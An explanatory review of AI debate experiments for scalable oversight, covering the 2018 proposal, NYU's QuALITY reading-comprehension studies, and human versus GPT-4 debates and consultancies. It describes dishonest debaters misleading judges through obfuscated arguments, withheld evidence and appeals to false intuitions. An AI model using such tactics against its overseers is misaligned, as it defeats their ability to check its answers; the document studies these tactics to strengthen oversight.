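# Human Judges of AI Debates: What the Experiments Found and Why They Disagree

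## What is an AI debate, and how do researchers measure whether it helps a human judge?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two debaters, usually copies of the same language model, defend opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train such AI systems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the wider problem of keeping human supervision accurate as AI systems grow more capable.

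The judge may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one. (The word "debate" also has a second use in AI research, for methods in which several models discuss a problem and settle it by majority vote. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, that is a different thing: it has no judge.)

### The problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their outputs, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method needs raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform some harder ones but can still recognise when a machine does them well, as when a robot does a backflip. On still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the rater to notice. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable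 Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that when raters miss such flaws, training on their ratings produces models that sound truthful but may not be.

In the 2018 proposal, a second system looks for flaws in the first system's answer. Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. Whether this leads to the truth depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

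Their toy example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. By design, the exchange leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the Alaskan summer, and Hawaii. If both debaters are strong, the line of argument they choose is also evidence about the ones they skip, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

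A mathematical example shows the logic more clearly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to $2^n$, far too many to count, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and after about $n$ steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues generalise this to any judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one that stays practical as problems grow). By checking one system's answers, such a judge can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with a short proof. With optimal play, a debate lets the judge solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger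 than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because people are not algorithms and real debaters do not play optimally.

Bob has an easy job in the prime-counting game because a false total always contains a false half that he can find. Errors in ordinary arguments may be harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so tangled that the opponent can only guess where the error is and has nothing to show the judge. Irving and colleagues also worried about the judge, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They left open whether people are above the threshold of ability that debate may require of a judge.

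Their formal test involved no people. Two programs looked at an image of a handwritten digit, claimed different labels for it and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that received only those pixels. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and chose the honest debater's label on 88.9% of the images when the debaters selected the six pixels.

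### One debate, from question to verdict

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. In most later experiments, researchers instead assign the correct answer to one debater (the honest debater) and an incorrect answer to the other (the dishonest debater), so that the judge's verdict is always either right or wrong.

Michael and colleagues staged such debates between people, about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One of their transcripts concerns "The Cool War", a story about a Russian spy named Pashkov. They picked this transcript because it was interesting, so it shows how the procedure works but may not be typical. The question was why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater had to argue that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the dishonest debater had to argue that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble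 for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

Both debaters wrote their opening arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's. The honest one quoted a report that the Cubans had been arrested, and their complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. The dishonest one quoted Pashkov himself telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." This was good evidence for the wrong answer, and the judge's confidence in the correct one fell to 30%. The judge also complained that the honest debater's evidence never mentioned arms. In the next round, the honest debater pointed out with some irritation that it had. The judge apologised, moved to 60% and asked how the framing worked.

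In the third round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had stolen from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car, and noted that the "disturbance" conversation comes earlier in the story. The dishonest debater supplied the longer quotation of the arms sale that the judge had been pressing for, in which Pashkov slips an invoice into his pocket. The judge then ended the debate, 99% confident in the correct answer, and remarked that the dishonest debater had not contested any of the later evidence.

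### Imitating a capability gap

To learn anything from such a trial, researchers need a question they know the answer to and a capability gap between debaters and judge, so that the judge could not have answered alone. In 2018 few AI systems outperformed people at anything worth debating in words, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better. The hidden-text design of the "Cool War" debate follows that suggestion, since the debaters have the story and the judge sees only the passages they quote. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with language models as debaters, and added a tool that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. A debater can still mislead the judge about what a passage means, but cannot pass off an invented line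 as a verified one.

In a milder version, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues used in two 2022 studies, the judge could open the whole text, but only for 90 seconds.

The third option is to have a stronger model write debates for a non-expert judge and hide nothing from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write debates about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and recruited lay readers online to judge the debates.

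These designs test somewhat different things. Hiding a text from the judge creates a gap that is easy to measure but narrow, because the judge lacks only a document and reasons as well as ever. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) expect future systems to differ from people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge as well, and they would prefer experiments to use gaps of that kind. Such gaps are hard to measure, and the judge no longer has verified quotations, which are the only part of a hidden-text debate that nobody has to take on trust.

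### QuALITY

Most of the early studies drew their questions from one dataset, *QuALITY*. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read long English texts, largely science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s, and write multiple-choice questions about them. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and the dataset has 6,737 questions with four options each.

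QuALITY is useful for debate because Pang and colleagues sorted its questions by whether people could answer them quickly. Five people tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer. If most of them got it wrong, the question went into a subset called HARD, which holds almost exactly half of the total. Unhurried readers do well even on HARD questions. In a sample, a majority vote of three of them was right on 89.1% of HARD questions and 93.5% of all questions. So the answers are in the text, but a quick look usually won't find them. Debate researchers typically keep only the correct option and the most tempting of the three wrong ones, which raises the score for blind guessing from 25% to 50%.

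### Compared with what?

Researchers can compare judges' accuracy with guessing or with a somewhat higher unaided baseline, the accuracy of judges who see only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues found that these judges were right 60% of the time, so the wording of the answers apparently hints at which one is correct. This is a little surprising because the judges in Michael and colleagues' study began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Perhaps people who feel that they are guessing are still right slightly more than half the time.

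Debaters also give the judge evidence as well as arguments, and the judge might do well on the evidence alone. To test this, a researcher can show the judge passages without any advocacy. The random pixels in the digit experiment served this purpose, since they gave the classifier the same amount of evidence but no debater had selected it.

Researchers most often compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues devised. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one system that may be lying. On the "Cool War" question, the consultant defended the wrong answer through eleven speeches and never quoted the passage about the planting of the invoice. The judge suspected that something was missing but still favored the wrong answer, at 60%.

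Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably too easy to beat, because consultants must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts every consultant scores exactly 50%. They would be more impressed if debate clearly beat the unaided baseline, or matched a judge who had read the whole article. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) built a tougher version of consultancy that they call double consultancy. The judge reads a case for each answer, side by side, but neither advocate sees the other's case, so any further gain from debate must come from rebuttal. With a model as judge, double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so a good part of debate's advantage over a lone consultant may come simply from hearing both sides.

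A study can also compare each judge's answers before and after a debate. Carro and colleagues did this, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy before the debate depends on what judges already believe, and it can be below chance because some of those beliefs are false. This design also shows how many judges switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, which a comparison between separate groups cannot do.

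The expert ceiling is the accuracy of someone with full access to the evidence. It is below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the answer key.

With a baseline and a ceiling in hand, one can ask how much of the distance between them debate covers:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{debate} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out a formula of the same form, which Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced for strong models that learn from weak models' labels. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges reached 84% accuracy, against 74% in consultancy and an estimated ceiling of 92.5%. With the same judges and verdicts, debate closed $(84 - 50)/(92.5 - 50)$, or 80%, of the gap between chance and the ceiling, but $(84 - 74)/(92.5 - 74)$, or about 54%, of the gap between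 consultancy and the ceiling.

The ceiling matters as well, and it is the softest of the three numbers. Here are the same results with the 92.5% estimate, with the (rounded) 89% that unhurried readers scored on HARD questions, and with a perfect score:

| Baseline | Ceiling 89% | Ceiling 92.5% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (50%) | 87% | 80% | 68% |
| Consultancy (74%) | 67% | 54% | 38% |

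So "debate closes most of the gap" and "debate closes about a third of the gap" can both describe the same experiment. The closer the baseline is to the ceiling, the more a change of a point or two in either figure alters the share of the gap that debate closes.

These figures do not account for chance, so the studies also report p-values and confidence intervals. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the two conditions did not really differ. Michael and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. When Carro and colleagues tested judges on a question related to the one debated, accuracy was 58.4%, with an interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the 50%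 expected from guessing.

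## Why did one- and two-turn debates fail to help human readers?

In 2022, a group at New York University tested debate on QuALITY questions twice, first with one written argument for each answer and then with a rebuttal added. Neither version made human judges more accurate. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) describes the aim as getting people to answer hard questions about a text reliably without spending the roughly 20 minutes it takes to read it. The judges' lack of reading time stood in for a lack of expertise. People wrote the arguments because the language models of the time handled long texts poorly. If skilled, well-paid writers could not help a judge, models were unlikely to do better.

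### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers from 112 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork for the first experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. A writer read a whole story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations ("snippets") of up to 250 characters each. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct. For every judge who picked their answer, they earned a bonus of $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect, since a wrong answer is harder to defend. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments on 112 passages, half of them for correct answers.

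The judges were 194 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they started a 90-second timer, which opened the story. In the first condition, they saw only the story. The second added the snippets for both answers, and clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the text. The third also added the arguments. Workers rotated through all three conditions but never saw the same question twice, and three workers judged each question.

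Judges did best with the story and snippets, and worst with the story alone. Parrish and colleagues report the exact accuracies separately for each way they had chosen the wrong answer. Some wrong answers had fooled most of the hurried readers who tested the questions for QuALITY, some were the ones that people who read the whole story found most tempting, and about half met both criteria.

| Wrong answer chosen because it | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
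|---|---|---|---|
| fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| tempted unhurried readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| did both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by roughly 2 to 5. Parrish and colleagues say only that the arguments had no clear effect, which seems right for differences this small. Still, accuracy fell in all three rows when the arguments were added, so it is hard to see a hidden benefit.

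The written arguments did not help readers, but the quoted snippets did, even though writers defending the wrong answer had chosen half of them. The pixels chosen by debaters in the 2018 digit experiment helped in a similar way. If the quotations count as part of the debate, as they do in hidden-text designs, single-turn debate did 1 to 5 points better than the story alone. The experiment did not test quotations chosen by a neutral helper, who might have done just as well or better.

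One reason may be that judges hardly read the arguments. They spent a median of 54 seconds with snippets and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Two arguments can total 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, which is too much to read in three extra seconds. So judges either skimmed the arguments or read them in place of some of the story.

A follow-up survey supports this. Of the 91 workers who completed it, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21, nearly a quarter, said they mistrusted and ignored them, some from the start and some after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. Workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who said they did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. It is sensible for a judge in a hurry to ignore an advocate who may well be lying, but this means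 the experiment was partly a test of arguments that people had decided not to use.

Judges who did use the arguments were not always responding to their content. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although correct arguments were no longer than incorrect ones.

### Adding a rebuttal

The two writers on a question worked independently, so their arguments often did not address the same points. One question was about what showed the humbleness of a space pilot named Si. The writer defending the correct answer described his surprise when a woman in the exclusive Kudos Room recognises him as a celebrity. The writer defending the incorrect answer described his indifference to a gold watch he received at a banquet. Both arguments make Si sound fairly humble, and neither writer mentioned the other's scene. A judge had to decide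 which scene the question writer had in mind, without either side explaining what was wrong with the other's case.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that this independence was part of the problem. In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they paid a new group of professional writers to write counter-arguments. Each writer saw both existing arguments on a question and rebutted one of them, adding more snippets if they wished.

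Their printed example, which they picked at random, asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some human passengers. According to the correct answer, the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its master. According to the incorrect answer, it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are hunting them. A judge who saw the arguments first read these two:

- For the correct answer, the writer quotes the machine pleading with the passengers not to hurt themselves because its "masters will be displeased". The ship gives in and agrees to return to the Moon once a passenger named Kane threatens to kill everyone. The writer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters.
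- For the incorrect answer, the writer quotes the same line about displeased masters. The plural shows that the ship has more than one master, and a demand for unharmed captives is, the writer says, typical of bounty hunters.

The judge recorded a first verdict, then read the counter-arguments. The writer attacking the correct answer calls the first argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and quotes a passenger's comparison to "rabbits in a snare". The writer attacking the incorrect answer repeats that there are no bounty hunters in the story, and quotes the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

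That last quotation, which the rebuttal brought out, is strong evidence. But the most important fact in the dispute is that the story never mentions a bounty, and no snippet can prove that. The judge has the story and can search it for the word "bounty". On this question, searching would probably help a reader more than weighing the four pieces of writing.

The researchers recruited 32 freelancers with strong written English and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges also had more time than those in the first experiment, up to five minutes for each of their two verdicts, with the story open. Only the first experiment gave judges 90 seconds, though Michael and colleagues later described both that way. For comparison, the judges also answered questions with the story and snippets but no arguments.

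Readers answered on a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three positions on each side indicated increasing confidence in one of the two answers. The researchers first used a simple payment scheme, then one that rewarded caution more. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts, excluding abstentions.

| Payment scheme and verdict | Arguments shown? | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
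|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Simple, first | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Simple, second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Simple, second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Cautious, first | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Cautious, first | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Cautious, second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
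| Cautious, second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who saw arguments had an error rate about three percentage points higher than judges who did not. Under the cautious scheme, this difference disappeared. The counter-arguments made very little difference under either scheme. Accuracy under the cautious scheme rose between the first and second verdicts, but it rose about as much for judges who saw no arguments.

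Excluding abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the arguments, the counter-arguments or the payment scheme on accuracy, alone or in combination. But with only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a real effect of a few points in either direction.

### Why caution removed the apparent harm

The payment schemes are worth working through, because they show where the extra errors went. Under the simple scheme, Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 for an abstention. Moving the slider one step from the middle earned $0.30 if the answer was right and cost $0.05 if it was wrong. A judge who gives an answer probability $p$ of being right should therefore choose it over abstaining when

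$$0.30p - 0.05(1-p) > 0.15,$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 57%. Under the cautious scheme, abstaining paid $0.20, and one step paid $0.35 or cost $0.17. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 71%. (The researchers calculated expected pay in steps of five percentage points and so give the thresholds as 60% and 75%.) Full confidence also became less attractive, since the reward for being right at the end of the slider fell from $0.60 to $0.45 while the penalty for being wrong barely changed.

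Suppose a judge would be 75% sure of the correct answer after looking at the story and the snippets, and a decent argument for the wrong answer lowers this to 65%. The judge should still answer under the simple scheme but abstain under the cautious one. If arguments make judges less sure without making them better informed, the arguments should cause extra errors under the simple scheme and extra abstentions under the cautious one.

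The table fits this fairly well. Arguments lowered the share of correct verdicts by 2.0 to 2.7 points in all four comparisons, so the cautious scheme did not bring back the lost correct answers. Under the simple scheme, wrong verdicts rose by about three points and abstentions fell slightly. Under the cautious scheme, abstentions rose by two to three points and wrong verdicts fell slightly. Whether the cautious scheme removed the harm depends on how bad an abstention is. Abstaining is much better than being wrong if someone can pass the unresolved question to a better-informed person, but if every question needs an answer now, the arguments were about as unhelpful as under the simple scheme.

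Doubt alone would not explain why, under the simple scheme, judges who read arguments were more often wrong with high confidence. The effect of the cautious scheme's payments is also hard to isolate, because the researchers introduced the scheme partway through and changed the instructions too. In a survey after the pilot, several judges had said they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought their task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. The researchers then told judges that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer and that frequent abstentions would not disqualify them. Judges also had more practice by then. The payments, the instructions or the practice could have made them more careful.

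### Testing the explanations

Michael and colleagues, from the same group, later suggested several reasons for the two null results. One is that judges could learn more by skimming the story than from the debaters, so they gave the debaters little attention. The completion times and the survey in the first experiment support this. So does the accuracy in the second, where judges who saw no arguments were already right on about 81% of the questions they answered. Even unhurried readers reach only about 90%, so the arguments could not have raised accuracy much.

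The questions may also have suited skimming. Pang and colleagues asked unhurried readers how much of a text each question required. The readers said a third or more for only 26.1% of HARD questions, slightly more than the 21.7% for easier ones. If the deciding evidence usually lies in a smaller part of the story, one click on a good snippet may take the judge to it, and an argument about the snippet then adds little.

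A pilot for the first experiment varied the time limit between 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and performance hardly changed. If arguments become useful when judges cannot skim the story, they should have helped more at 60 seconds, and they did not. But a shorter limit also leaves less time to read the arguments, so the pilot can't really separate the two effects. Taking the story away would have been a better test. The pilot for the second experiment did begin with unlimited time and no story, but the researchers used it to select judges and set time limits.

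Of the possible explanations, the second experiment tested the lack of rebuttal most directly. Adding one round of counter-arguments made no measurable difference, which weakens that explanation. Weak writing is not an obvious cause either. The researchers rated a sample of the writing from 1 to 10 according to whether they could think of a better argument. Every category averaged above 7, and counter-arguments for the correct answer scored highest, at 7.9. About 90% of those counter-arguments, and 85% of the ones for incorrect answers, clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to attack.

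Later work with models also suggests that adding a second turn makes little difference in itself. Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to win one- and two-turn debates and found that a model judge was equally accurate with both. The judge could not read the story, so skimming cannot explain that result.

A debate with a fixed last turn may differ from one that can always continue. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters who may face another reply always have a reason not to lie. The counter-argument writers didn't have that reason, because they knew they had the last word. They were also paid more for misleading judges. They earned $0.75 for each judge who failed to choose the correct answer when they argued against it, but only $0.20 for each judge they won over when they argued for it. In the alien-ship debate, one writer says that the masters are "likely bounty hunters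 from context clues". A third turn would have let the other side ask which clues. Neither experiment tested whether the possibility of another reply matters. The result from Arnesen and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because both of their formats ended after a known number of turns.

Judges also could not ask questions. The judge in the "Cool War" debate got to the truth partly by demanding evidence about the arms sale, but a judge in the 2022 experiments who misunderstood an argument stayed confused. While developing their own method, Michael and colleagues tried debates without judge participation, which continued until both debaters agreed to stop. Judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and debaters could not tell whether they had dealt with a point, so they sometimes argued it again. Many debates also ended too early because the honest debater, who knew the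 story, overestimated how convincing the case looked to someone who did not. These are impressions from pilots, without accuracy figures, but they describe a problem that better writing would not fix.

Finally, some questions may be poorly suited to debate. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when one answer was plainly false, its defender was at a strong disadvantage and had to lie or take facts out of context. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers could be defensible, even if one was better. Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates about a short story, wrote in a reply to Bowman's post that people often cannot say why they think a text implies something, because the impression comes from style, word choice and expectations that they cannot fully trace. An honest debater can then be right but have little evidence to show the judge. Barnes doubted that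 this was the main problem in the single-turn experiment, though, and guessed that the debates were too shallow.

Skimming seems to be the best supported of these explanations, and the lack of a first rebuttal seems to be the least supported. Neither experiment varied whether judges could ask questions or whether the debate's length was open-ended, so the effects of these factors can't be determined from them. Michael and colleagues later hid the story, let judges ask questions and removed the length limit at the same time, so their better result doesn't show which change mattered most.

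### How far the null results reach

The two experiments suggest that showing hurried readers the best case for each answer beside the evidence does not give them a large advantage. They are much less informative about judges who depend on the debaters for their information. Debate is meant for that situation, since a person supervising an AI system will often have no source text to skim.

The researchers were mostly careful not to generalize too far from these results. Parrish and colleagues wrote that the single-turn result was not strong evidence against debate in general, and Bowman called it "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. The two-turn paper concludes that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension questions, which is too broad a conclusion for an experiment with one rebuttal and an open text. Bowman's comment on the second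 result was narrower. He remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with limited time and discussion.

Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018, replied to the single-turn result that he strongly suspected debates with more turns could handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated. He wrote that if they could not, it would significantly change his view of debate or of the nature of human reasoning.

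## Why did longer debates between human experts help?

In 2023, Michael and colleagues at New York University ran the kind of longer debate that Christiano had in mind. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. The most likely reason is that an informed opponent brought out evidence that a lone dishonest expert could hold back.

### The protocol, step by step

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The questions came from the HARD subset of QuALITY. The researchers kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, and dropped those that readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story.

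A debate went like this:

1. The judge read the question and both answers, and gave each answer a probability.
2. Both debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time. A speech could run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word.
3. The judge wrote back with questions, doubts or demands for evidence, and updated the probabilities. The debaters could see these.
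4. The judge either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round. In later rounds the debaters spoke in turn, so one could answer what the other had just written.
5. When the judge stopped, the latest probabilities became the verdict. Everyone then learned the correct answer and filled in a survey.

Because the openings were simultaneous, the dishonest debater had to invent a story before seeing the honest debater's opening. The software also held back each round's speeches until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

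In consultancy, the judge questioned one expert in the same way and also chose when to stop. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because people misread stories and make honest mistakes. Judges instead had to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, though they still punished obvious lies. In one debate, about a story called "Stalemate in Space", the debater defending the correct answer lied, the opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer.

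### How the judge's score worked

Each judge received a score at the end:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answers 50–50 at once scores −1. Before any penalty for continuing, certainty in the correct answer scores 0 and 99% confidence in the wrong one scores about −6.6. Judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. The researchers paid everyone by the hour and used the scores only to rank people on leaderboards.

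The penalty gives the judge a reason to stop when more talk won't help. Going from 90% to 92% confidence improves the expected score by about 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for another round. A judge stuck at 50% must move to about 63% for one answer or the other to make up for the same penalty. Debaters had no such penalty because it would have let a debater who expected to lose gain by arguing badly and finishing sooner.

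The researchers ran the "Cool War" question, about why the spy Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans, in all four of their settings. Two used human experts and two used GPT-4, the OpenAI language model released that year. In the human debate, the judge continued twice and finished at 99% on the correct answer, which gives $\log_2(0.99) - 0.05 \times 2 \approx -0.11$. The same arithmetic for the others, counting only rounds after the first as extra, gives:

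| Session | Answer defended | Rounds | Final probability on correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | Both | 3 | 99% | −0.11 |
| Human consultancy | Wrong | 11 | 40% | −1.82 |
| GPT-4 debate | Both | 7 | 65% | −0.92 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | Correct | 3 | 99% | −0.11 |

The judge of the human consultancy would have done much better by answering 50–50 and ending the session. In the GPT-4 debate, both debaters kept quoting the same line about favouring a "disturbance close to the United States", and each said it supported its own side. The judge asked six times for more detail, quotations or direct replies, then gave up, remarking "circular at this point". The GPT-4 consultant had the easier job of defending the correct answer, so its high score doesn't show that it was a better consultant than the human one.

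### Results from 413 sessions

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round (characters) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

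Judges did better than guessing in every setting. The difference between human debate and human consultancy had a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the two GPT-4 settings, or between either of them and the human settings.

The statistical evidence for the difference in length is much stronger. Human debates took fewer rounds than any other setting (p < 0.0001), so longer sessions do not explain why judges of debates were more accurate. These judges also saw less of the story, 3.5% on average, compared with 5.8% in human consultancies. The researchers suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims, so consultants must keep quoting. A debater's claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

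Human debate was also the only setting in which judges scored better on average than −1, the score for answering 50–50 at the start. They beat it by only 0.11, a small margin for judges who were right 84% of the time. If they had always given 84% to the answer they favoured, they would have averaged about −0.63 before the penalty for extra rounds. Their actual average before the penalty was lower, about −0.8, because they were too sure when they were wrong.

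The calibration figures show the same weakness. The researchers sorted final verdicts into bands by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Judges were best calibrated in human debates, but when they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Human debate's lead may come partly from having the most sessions, because chance adds more error to this measure when each band has few verdicts.

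Dishonest human consultants got the judge to choose the wrong answer 40% of the time. This puzzled some readers, who thought a consultant should succeed half the time just by refusing to answer any questions and leaving the judge to guess. But an honest consultant had every reason to talk, so silence would have revealed a dishonest one, and the judge, who knew which answer the consultant was defending, could have chosen the other.

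### Why GPT-4 was easier to catch when it was wrong

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. By contrast, judges with human consultants did much better when the consultant defended the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues attribute this to how badly GPT-4 lied. When it told a clumsy lie, or let slip a good argument for the other side under questioning, the judge had strong evidence that it was arguing for the wrong answer. When the consultant was honest, the judge had no equally strong evidence of that, because failing to find a lie didn't rule one out.

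In feedback sessions, judges shared ways to exploit this. They could ask for a summary of the whole story, because GPT-4 sometimes revealed the correct answer while summarising. They could also ask about the other answer, or watch for quotations unrelated to the argument around them. The GPT-4 consultant on the "Cool War" question agreed to argue the opposing case as soon as the judge asked. A human consultant could have claimed that the story contained no evidence for the other side.

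This was a weakness of a 2023 model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful and honest, and the researchers concede that they may not have found the best prompt for it. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes similar trouble with two later models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In that project, people with no programming experience tried to work out what a piece of code would output, while models argued for the answers. The team stopped after two pilots, mainly because it could not get the models to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

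GPT-4 was a weak debater too. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated quotations it had already given, against 3% for people. Judges rated how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments at 1.6 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for people. If the debaters barely answer each other, an opponent adds little, which may be why GPT-4 debate did no better than GPT-4 consultancy. (A human average of 2.5 isn't high either.)

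### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, allowing several per session. The accuracy figures imply about 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies, and the published percentages match those totals.

| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
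| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest expert played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Question or answer key was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

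The most common cause of judges' mistakes in consultancy, missing evidence, does not arise in debate because the opponent can supply it. A judge can also get the evidence from a dishonest consultant, but this is slow and the judge has to know what to ask for. For example, the question in one consultancy about the story "Muck Man" was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a body altered for life on another planet. The consultant wrongly argued that it was superhuman powers, when the correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

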